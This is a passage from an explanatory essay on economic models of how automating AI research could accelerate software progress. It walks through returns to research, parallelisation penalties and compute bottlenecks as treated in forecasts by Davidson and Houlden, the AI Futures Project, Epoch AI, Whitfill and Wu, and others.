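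Even while r is above 1, training time could slow the loop. If every improvement required a new training run lasting several months, progress couldn't become much faster than one improvement per run. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For instance, a 30-fold gain would let developers train a system with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson expect training to delay an acceleration rather than prevent one, though they regard the question as open.

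### Several kinds of research at once

AI systems could also do research on chips, and the money they earn could buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In this model, growth accelerates if these links and the extra research that a richer economy can fund together outweigh diminishing returns.

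Cunningham and colleagues explain that a modeller can apply the condition by listing everything that accumulates, such as software and chips, and arranging the effects among these stocks in a square matrix, M. Each entry is the percentage by which additions to one stock rise when another stock, or the same one, is 1% larger. Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of M, which measures the overall strength of the feedback, is above 1.

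If software is the only stock, M contains one number, 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so the simple condition is a special case of the general one.

Links between two sectors can make both accelerate even if each would fizzle on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% better software raises software progress by 0.8%, and 1% better chips raise chip progress by 0.7%. Without links, both sectors fizzle. If 1% more progress in either sector also raises progress in the other by 0.3%, the dominant eigenvalue is about 1.05, and both accelerate. If the cross-effects are only 0.2%, it is about 0.96, and both still fizzle.

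Two sectors that would each fizzle alone can speed up together, but only if the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of their shortfalls from 1. In the example, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.3, so their product is 0.06. Cross-effects of 0.3 each give 0.09, which is enough, but cross-effects of 0.2 each give only 0.04.

A lower λ in chip research weakens every effect that works by adding chip researchers, so it also lowers the eigenvalue if difficulty is unchanged. But some feedback doesn't involve researchers. A developer with better AI earns more, buys more chips and trains still better AI, and the parallelisation penalty doesn't apply to any of those steps. An r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out accelerating progress in AI as a whole.

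In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that modelled output grows towards infinity at a finite date. They also find that bottlenecks don't change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. However, the simulation uses a simplified economy, and its inputs include the same uncertain returns to software research.

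### Are today's loops strong enough?

In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. AI doesn't yet do all the research, so they can't assume that research effort rises in proportion to software. They multiply three numbers instead, and progress accelerates without extra outside inputs if the product is above 1:

- the returns to research, r
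- the proportional increase in research effort from a given increase in AI capabilities
- the increase in AI capabilities from a proportional increase in software efficiency

The paper puts r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. It measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Past systems gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and the paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect.

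With those values, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer system made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

There is little direct evidence of how much each point raises productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%, and Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

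The paper concludes that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, which seems a fair reading of weak evidence. The evidence may be even weaker than it appears, because staff were describing their own work, while research also depends on computing. The paper cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour is worth only about 3% per point.

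The loop would be stronger if algorithmic progress were tenfold a year, the paper's highest figure, and research inputs still tripled. In that case, r would be about 2.1, and 7% per point would be enough.

The parallelisation penalty also affects the calculation, because the paper treats a productivity gain like any other increase in research effort, and the penalty built into r reduces the gain's value. If AI makes researchers faster without adding to their number, the penalty should not apply. With λ at 0.4, the threshold would then fall from 15% to about 6%. The observed 9% would exceed it, but the 3% that allows for labour's share would not.

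The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest systems may be adding more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

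If the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which can happen when AI is good at improving only some parts of a system. Suppose a system runs two processes, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only the second. Progress may accelerate at first, but even if the second process came to need no computing, the system would be only twice as efficient. Further progress would then depend on the first process, which AI hasn't learned to improve.

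## What the exponent does to the pace of change

When AI systems take over the research, the workforce suddenly grows, and the parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how far the pace of research jumps. Better software then keeps enlarging the workforce, and λ helps determine how quickly research speeds up or slows down.

### The jump and the acceleration

Suppose that before automation, software improved at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, tripling every year and doubling every seven and a half months. A thousandfold increase in researchers multiplies the pace by about 126 if λ is 0.7, so software doubles in under two days. If λ is 0.3, the pace rises only about eightfold, and a doubling takes about a month.

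The later acceleration depends on λ − β, since the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). In terms of r,

λ − β = λ·(1 − 1/r)

If r is 1.2, the term in brackets is one sixth, so λ − β is about 0.12 when λ is 0.7 and 0.05 when λ is 0.3. In both cases each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

To find that time, let g be the growth rate just after the jump, let ε stand for λ − β, and set the software level at that moment to 1. Then

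dA/dt = g·A^(1+ε), which gives A = (1 − ε·g·t)^(−1/ε)

A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = 1/(ε·g). At its starting rate, software would double in ln 2/g, so A takes 1/(ε·ln 2) initial doubling times to become infinite. The table combines this result with the jump, for a thousandfold workforce and an r of 1.2.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the pace of research | 1,000 times | 126 times | 8 times |
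| Initial doubling time | 5.5 hours | 1.8 days | 29 days |
| Initial doubling times until infinity | 8.7 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Calendar time until infinity | 2 days | 23 days | 2.3 years |

The infinity in the bottom row marks the point where the model stops being valid, so the row is not a forecast. The model becomes unbelievable well before then, when software would have to double faster than anyone could test a change to it.

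The table is more useful for comparing the columns. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.3 makes the wait 37 times as long. The smaller jump accounts for a factor of 16, and the gentler acceleration for only 2.3. A forecaster who checks only whether r is above 1 will therefore miss most of the exponent's effect.

### A loop that fizzles

The jump also matters when the loop slows down. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so that each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by 19%. The workforce again grows a thousandfold, which raises the growth rate from 1.1 to about 138 a year. From then on,

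growth rate = 138·A^(−0.3)

The rate falls back to 1.1 once software has improved ten-million-fold, when A^0.3 reaches 126. This takes (126 − 1)/(0.3 × 138), or about three years. At the old rate, the same improvement would have taken nearly fifteen years.

Most of the progress comes early. After one month, software is nearly 150 times better. After a year, it is about 270,000 times better, a gain that would have taken more than eleven years at the pace before automation. At that point it is still improving three times as fast as it did before automation. Forecasters call this outcome a fizzle, although the change might seem large to people living through it.

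If r stays at 0.7, λ changes how long software takes to improve but not how far it gets before the old pace returns. For a workforce that grows N-fold, the total improvement is N^(r/(1−r)), which doesn't include λ. The ten-million-fold gain takes 2.1 years if λ is 1 and 6.2 years if λ is 0.3. With λ at 0.3, software improves only about 350-fold in the first year.

The total improvement is very sensitive to r. The old pace would return after a thousandfold improvement if r were 0.5, and after a trillionfold improvement if r were 0.8.

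These calculations assume that software can improve without limit, that the laboratory never runs short of chips for experiments, and that the whole AI workforce arrives at once. If AI takes over the research gradually, it will have made some of the easier improvements before it can do all the work, so the final step to full automation will matter less.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden drop the first two of those assumptions in their August 2025 simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They put a ceiling on software and include research compute as an input, which they hold constant. The simulation doubles the software level, records how long that took, and calculates how long the next doubling will take:

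next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p·(1/r − 1))

Here p measures the diminishing returns to parallel labour. If parallel labour doubled overnight, the pace of research would rise by a factor of 2^p. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 and assume that labour drives half of software progress and experiments the other half, so p is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Doubling the labour therefore speeds up research by 23%. The r in the rule is p/β, because chips don't increase along with the AI workforce.

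After each doubling, the simulation also lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, the first few doublings each take about 3% less time than the one before. After a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, r falls below 1 and the doublings start to take longer.

The simulation has four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
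|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly over the range for the ceiling, and evenly on a logarithmic scale for the other three. They equate a year of recent progress with a tenfold gain in effective compute, so a ten-million-fold improvement, as in the fizzling example, would be seven years of progress, near the bottom of their range for the ceiling.

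Davidson and Houlden based the initial speed-up on several rough estimates. Five AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would become if 30 AI systems running at 30 times human speed replaced each human researcher. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which Davidson and Houlden converted to 10 for software alone. When the researchers were asked about each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times.

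Davidson and Houlden also calculated from their own equations that the pace would increase by a factor of 15. Thirty times as many researchers multiply it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirty times the speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. They chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems will already have sped up research and used up some easy improvements.

λ matters less in this calculation than in the thousandfold example, since it doesn't reduce the gain from speed. With λ at 0.3 the total would be 9, and with λ at 1 it would be 30.

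The simulation takes the initial speed-up from the range in the table instead of calculating it from λ, so p affects only how quickly the pace changes afterwards. Davidson and Houlden call p less important than the other inputs, which is true within their simulation, but partly because they made the initial speed-up a separate input.

They also draw r and p independently for each run, so among runs with the same r, those with a higher p also have a higher β. Their reason is that the best evidence is about r, which is reasonable if AI researchers lose as much from working in parallel as the people in the historical record did.

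### What the simulation found

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years will. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A year of AI progress means the recent annual gains from better software and more compute combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

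A laboratory that kept up a sixfold software speed-up for a year would therefore make three years of AI progress, and one that kept up a twentyfold speed-up would make ten. Under the assumed range for the initial speed-up, the chance of starting at 6 or more is about 60%, and the chance of starting at 20 or more is about 17%, compared with 57% and 18% in the simulation before rounding. The assumed initial speed-up alone nearly reproduces the results over a full year, presumably because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down.

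The later acceleration matters more over four months. Making three years of progress in four months requires an average speed-up of 18. Only about 21% of runs start that fast, but 41% reach that average over the period.

Davidson and Houlden tried two variants. One allows for the time needed to train new AI systems, which changes the results by only a percentage point or two. In the other, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. They suspect the increase comes from this variant's more favourable values for r and the ceiling.

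### Criticism of the inputs

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that its formal presentation hides how little is known about the inputs, and gave the ceiling as the main example. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They also list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people, such as higher-quality data (a factor of 3 to 300) and a better learning algorithm than the brain's (3 to 30).

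The reader found nothing in the paper to rule out a factor for data of three thousand or three million. They also saw no justification for the estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour and worried that casual readers would assume the forecast rested on much more evidence than it does.

Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. Writing out the mathematics lets others substitute their own guesses. He maintained that the paper contains evidence about the ceiling. For example, ten years of progress would need about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, more than machine learning has achieved. But he agreed that the estimate for fundamental improvements was especially ungrounded, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. He also removed the word "exactly"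 from the paper's description of what it forecasts.

The reader was right about the ceiling, and the complaint about parallel labour is also fair, because an exponent of 0.6 has no better support than the 0.7 or 0.4 that other forecasters use. But the result for three years of progress probably depends less on the ceiling or the exponent than on the initial speed-up, which is based on a few interviews and rough calculations. The 60% probability is mostly a guess about that speed-up.

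### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Its *AI Futures Model*, released that December, separates coding, which makes experiments quicker to carry out, from research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, which makes each one more valuable. Other models combine the two skills.

The model calculates research effort in three steps:

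1. It combines the coding labour of people and AI systems, and raises the total to a power of about 0.5.
2. It combines the result with research compute to get the rate at which the company completes experiments.
3. It multiplies that rate by the company's research taste.

The parallelisation penalty applies only in step 1. A hundred times as much coding labour counts as the original programmers working ten times as fast, and limited research compute then reduces the gain further. At the start of 2026, the forecasters' median estimate was that AI gave leading companies the equivalent of 1.8 times as many software engineers, which in the model is equivalent to the original engineers working about 1.3 times as fast. The forecasters use the same exponent for people and AI systems, though one of them agreed that separate exponents would be better.

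Improvements in taste avoid the penalty, so doubling taste doubles research effort. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and AI systems move up the same scale as effective compute grows. The scale implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the human median would find research ideas about 50 times better. Nobody has observed a researcher that far above the median, so it is unclear how far the scale holds.

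Once AI has fully automated coding, better coding helps less and less because the company is short of research compute. Progress in the model can still accelerate through what the forecasters call a taste-only singularity, in which taste improves quickly enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. This requires taste to double more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, a condition that doesn't include λ.

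With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, 38% of simulations meet this condition. In his median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. But companies also keep getting more chips, so the model gives a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans by more than they outperform the median professional, at nearly every cognitive task. Lifland raises the figure to 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out automated research on chips.

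The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit than the equivalent number of extra workers, which Davidson and Houlden use. But taste is hard to measure. The project used the speed at which AI has passed through the human range on other skills to estimate how fast taste improves.

### A simpler model with a harsher exponent

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa built a version with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His version leaves out research taste and assumes that AI never fully automates the work. People concentrate on whatever AI can't do yet, so if AI can do 99% of tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour.

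Kwa's assumptions imply an exponent on labour of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so the hundredfold concentration of labour speeds up research only 1.6 to 5 times. In most of his simulations, AI research still produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035 as in early 2026. Software's proportional growth rate falls in this model, but it starts very high, and companies keep adding chips.

Kwa also varied the share of research progress attributed to labour rather than compute, which changes the exponent, and found that this hardly affects when AI reaches 99% automation. Compute and automation both grow so quickly in his model that either can drive progress. The date depends more on β and on how quickly better AI translates into more automated tasks.

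### Updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project has since revised its model several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasters' median dates for fully automated coding more than a year earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, but made only minor changes to what happens afterwards.

The August revision changed more. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project also began simulating the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the other direction, preliminary results from a test of research taste led Lifland to raise the advantage of top researchers from 3.7 to 4 and to assume that AI acquires taste slightly faster. Neither change concerns the penalty on parallel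 coding.

By November the forecasters had evidence about a real speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters infer that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

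Other commentators are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on internal use at OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

Even with an accurate measurement of the speed-up, forecasters could not estimate λ without knowing how much parallel labour the AI systems had added. If a 1.7-fold gain came entirely from additional parallel labour, it would take 2.1 times as much labour with λ at 0.7, and 5.9 times as much with λ at 0.3. If the gain came from people working faster or choosing better experiments, it would provide no information about λ.

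## Research compute as a limit on extra researchers

A laboratory that hires many more researchers may speed up its research only a little, either because the newcomers duplicate their colleagues' work and make the results harder to combine, or because they have plenty of new ideas but no chips to test them on. The parallelisation exponent, λ, is meant to measure the first kind of loss. But someone who knows only that the staff grew tenfold while progress became 2.5 times as fast will infer an exponent of 0.4 in both cases.

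Using fewer but faster researchers would help with the first problem. It would not help with the second, because faster researchers would also have to wait for chips. In that case the laboratory needs more research compute.

Forecasters can easily confuse the parallelisation penalty with the limit set by research compute, because models of both use the same equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines AI labour as the number of chips multiplied by software efficiency, applies λ to that product, and leaves out experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses experimental compute in place of labour, so its λ measures the returns to running more experiments.

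Davidson and Greenblatt ran into this problem in an online exchange. Davidson said his median for λ was 0.4. Greenblatt objected that 1,000 average researchers would then achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which he found hard to believe. For smaller changes in workforce size, he thought 0.4 was possible but gave 0.55 as his own median. He then suggested that they might be discussing different quantities, since Davidson's figure seemed to include the shortage of compute.

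### Putting researchers and chips in one equation

To separate the two losses, a modeller can give each its own parameter, as Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu do in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. With K for research compute and L for labour, their equation for the growth rate of software is

(dA/dt)/A = θ·F(K, L)^λ·A^(−β)

F is the research input. It has the constant elasticity of substitution form that the Full Takeoff Model also uses:

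F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that wants to keep costs down uses σ% more chips per researcher.

When σ is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the supply of chips limits research input however much labour is added. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, F = K^γ·L^(1−γ). Extra labour then always increases research input, but only in proportion to L^(1−γ).

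Suppose a laboratory's labour grows a hundredfold while its chips stay the same. In the table, γ is one half and all values are relative to the starting point. For comparison, this increase in labour would make research 25 times as fast if λ were 0.7 and chips didn't matter.

| σ | Research input, F | F with unlimited labour | Pace of research if λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | No limit | 11 |
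| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | No limit | 5 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 (strong complements) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

In the last two rows, λ hardly matters, because the laboratory couldn't work more than twice as fast even with no parallelisation penalty.

The elasticity also changes the condition for the software feedback loop to accelerate. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the software level, and that research compute stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu show that the condition then depends on σ:

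- If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when λ is larger than β, as in the model without experiments.
- If σ is 1, it accelerates when (1 − γ)·λ is larger than β. In other words, the returns to research, r, have to exceed 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1.
- If σ is below 1, it keeps accelerating only if β is negative, which means that each improvement makes the next one easier.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers would then also have produced accelerating progress.

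### Counting the same shortage twice

In the Cobb–Douglas case, the exponent on labour alone is (1 − γ)·λ. If λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, an economist who watches a laboratory add staff without adding chips will measure an exponent of 0.4. A forecaster might mistake that 0.4 for λ and multiply it by 0.5 again to account for scarce chips. With the resulting exponent of 0.2, she would predict that a workforce 1,000 times as large makes research about 4 times as fast, instead of about 16 times.

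An estimate of the parallelisation penalty already includes the effect of having fewer chips per researcher if the number of chips stayed the same while the workforce grew. If chips grew along with the workforce, the estimate leaves this effect out, and a forecaster who wants to hold chips fixed has to add it. AI companies have expanded their computing even faster than their staff, so estimates from their recent history usually need this correction.

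### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. When compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company should use four times as much of it per researcher if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and the same amount if σ is 0.

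The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, depends on which inputs are used. When the inputs are researchers and research compute, the estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that researchers could replace chips quite easily. When the inputs are researchers and near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments about as large as the training runs of a company's leading models, the estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, but the result is compatible with 0, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

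The two calculations disagree because the price of a given amount of computing fell sharply relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, as they would if it had become cheaper and chips could replace researchers. But they did so even as experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments.

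Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data. In favour of the second, they point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed the result completely.

The second version has a serious weakness, however. They inferred a ratio of one unit of research compute to three of training compute from a figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. Research compute is then always a third of training compute, so once the calculation holds training compute constant, only the number of employees can vary. An estimate near 0 therefore means that hiring hardly responded to the relative price of chips. That might be because researchers can't replace experiments, or because companies can't find good researchers quickly.

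A fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never grew. If σ were 0, a decade of hiring would have added nothing to research input, and software progress should have slowed as the problems got harder, but no such slowdown is apparent. Researchers may have got better at learning from small experiments, an ability that Whitfill and Wu treat as constant. Davidson sees this lack of growth in near-frontier experiments as a mild reason for optimism about the feedback loop, because it suggests that past progress didn't depend much on running more of them and so wouldn't slow much if the supply of chips stopped growing.

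The data are also rough. One reader calculated that the method values OpenAI's research computing at about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024. The reply was that the error wouldn't bias the estimate of σ if it were proportionally the same everywhere, but that the gap should make people less confident in the estimate.

### How much fixed chips reduce the returns

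Other forecasters assume that σ is 1 and ask how much of past progress came from labour. Greenblatt's figures for language models give returns of about 1.5 if compute accounts for 40% of research input. These figures already apply a λ of 0.7 to workforce growth.

He got the 40% by asking how much slower researchers would work with a tenth of their compute, once they had adapted. His own guesses and some poll answers suggested they would be about 2.5 times slower. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, he gave compute an exponent of 0.4 and labour 0.6.

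If chips stop growing, only labour's 0.6 still counts, and the returns fall from 1.5 to 0.9, just below the threshold for acceleration. (Greenblatt's own first calculation came out well above the threshold. A commenter found a mistake in the method, which he acknowledged, and 0.9 is the corrected result.)

Small changes to the poll answer can move the corrected returns above or below 1. If researchers with a tenth of their computing would be only twice as slow, the returns are about 1.2, and if they would be three times as slow, about 0.7. The result also assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles effective labour speed. Davidson instead assumes that it doubles parallel labour twice, which equals 1.4 doublings of speed if λ is 0.7 and would raise the corrected returns from 0.9 to about 1.3. After the exchange, Greenblatt put the chance that software progress could accelerate without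 more chips at about 60%, up from 50%.

Epoch AI made a similar calculation in 2025 and reached a more pessimistic result. It used data on OpenAI since late 2022 and an estimate of how fast language models had become more efficient to train:

| | Continuous growth rate | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Epoch AI gave computing a weight of about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. With computing growing at 1.3 and labour at 0.85, total research input grows at (0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85), or about 1.15. Dividing software's growth rate of 1.1 by 1.15 gives returns of about 0.96. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, so the returns are multiplied by labour's one-third weight and fall to about 0.32.

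Epoch AI's other estimates measure research effort by counting published papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central values of r from these estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. A threefold cut reduces those values to between 0.4 and 0.6, so all of Epoch AI's central estimates fall below 1.

The size of the cut depends on the two-thirds weight on compute, which comes from OpenAI's budget. In a competitive market, a company that spends twice as much on chips as on researchers should gain twice as much from 1% more chips as from 1% more researchers. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59% of the combined spending. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and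 a broader set of research costs.

AI companies may not be in that position. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast, even though Anthropic spends more on chips than on researchers. If that guess is right, labour's weight is about 0.7 instead of a third, and the estimates from paper counts fall only to between 0.85 and 1.35. A company that can't hire good people fast enough would show this pattern, because it would spend the spare money on chips.

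Nobody has measured labour's weight directly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, sets it at one half, between Epoch AI's one third and Greenblatt's 0.6. When Davidson adjusted r one step at a time, correcting for fixed experimental compute lowered it only from 4 to 3, far less than a threefold cut. The estimates of labour's weight differ enough to change whether the loop speeds up or slows down.

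Even if compute's weight is correct today, it might become wrong later, because Cobb–Douglas keeps it constant even when one input grows much more than the other. Davidson gives the extreme example of researchers who think ten billion times faster. More thinking would then be worthless and more chips very valuable, so compute's weight would be close to 1.

### Bottlenecks among research tasks

Experiments are one example of a task that holds up the others. Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a more general model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth model takeoff forecasters borrow.) Research consists of many tasks, some done by machines, and the tasks are combined using the same kind of formula as researchers and chips. He argues that σ is typically about 0.5, which makes overall output a harmonic mean, an average that the slowest tasks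 dominate.

If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at what they do now, research becomes only 2.25 times as fast. If AI does half of the machines' work, and microscopes and other equipment do the rest, infinitely productive AI makes research only 1.44 times as fast.

AI speeds up research far more by taking over more tasks than by excelling at a few. Infinitely good AI could make research at most four times as fast if it took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, and at most 225 times as fast if it took over 90% of them. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over about half of those tasks, however good it is at them.

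Jones's main evidence for σ is a 2019 study he wrote with Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It used differences among the people on a team, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. He also points to his own field, economics, where a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field hasn't advanced at anything near that rate.

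He names software design and pure mathematics as fields where thinking makes up nearly all of the work and extremely capable AI could therefore multiply progress enormously. But in AI research, experiments cost more than thinking, if OpenAI's budget is typical. With σ at 0.5 and experiments at 59% of costs, infinitely good and plentiful AI researchers would make research only 1.7 times as fast with the same chips, or 2.9 times as fast if the company spent all its salary savings on more chips.

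Those ceilings hold only while the slow tasks stay slow. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Under Jones's assumptions, halving the share of tasks that hold research back raises the ceiling fourfold. That model leaves out experimental compute, however, and automation doesn't remove a laboratory's need for chips. The laboratory would have to learn more from each experiment or run experiments that need less compute.

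Davidson came to doubt that researchers and raw compute are strong complements after a commenter pointed out that the ratio of chips to researchers has changed by many orders of magnitude. If they were, a shortage of one input should already have held back AI research. He concluded that σ for raw compute should be above about 0.83. At σ = 0.83 with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research input sixfold, and no increase in labour alone could raise it more than 32-fold. He found the argument less convincing for near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less.

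### When better software makes experiments cheaper

An elasticity describes how chips and researchers combine at one moment, but it doesn't account for later software improvements, which can let the same chips run more experiments. Forethought notes that past algorithmic improvements have let the same chips do more training runs as well as more experiments. A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's study argued that doubling software efficiency would therefore double both the AI workforce and the number of experiments without any new chips.

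To test this, let κ (kappa) measure how far better software stretches research compute. At 0 it makes no difference to experiments, and at 1 doubling the software level doubles the number that the same chips can run. With chips constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to

F(A^κ·K, c·A)^λ·A^(−β)

where c·A is the AI workforce. If κ is 1, every doubling of software doubles both inputs, so F doubles too, whatever σ is. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and the loop accelerates if λ is larger than β. Even perfect complements impose no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu accepted the argument, provided that the same software progress benefits both experiments and AI labour.

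If κ is less than 1 and the inputs are complements, the number of experiments eventually determines the pace of progress. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(κλ−β), so with κ at 0.5, r has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate. Experiments mostly train systems, while AI researchers mostly run on systems that are already trained, so there is no reason to expect the compute needed for each to fall at the same rate. Greenblatt expects it to fall less for experiments that train a system from scratch.

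The argument is weaker for Epoch AI's corrected returns. Software also reduced the compute that experiments needed during the years Epoch AI used, which hid part of the growing difficulty of research. A modeller who adds this effect to the equation has to raise β to match the same history.

In the Cobb–Douglas case, the two changes cancel exactly. With λ at 1, Epoch AI's growth rates imply a β of about 1.05. Labour contributes 0.33 to the exponent on A, so the loop's growth rate is proportional to A^(0.33 − 1.05), or about A^(−0.71). If κ is 1, the fall in compute needed per experiment adds 0.67 to the exponent, but β also rises by 0.67, to about 1.71. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1 − 1.71), so each doubling of software still cuts it by nearly 40%. Experiments that need less compute can remove a hard ceiling, but adding them as a new advantage to an r estimated from past trends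 counts the same gain twice.

The ceiling may also return if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Better software reduces the compute needed for small experiments, but a company normally uses the same improvement to train a more capable system, and near-frontier experiments then have to involve more capable systems too. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute, and better algorithms don't change that ratio. A company could avoid this by holding its leading system at a fixed level of ability for a while and using each software improvement to reduce the compute needed for experiments at that level. It would then have more AI researchers, but they would not be more capable.

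### How large experiments need to be

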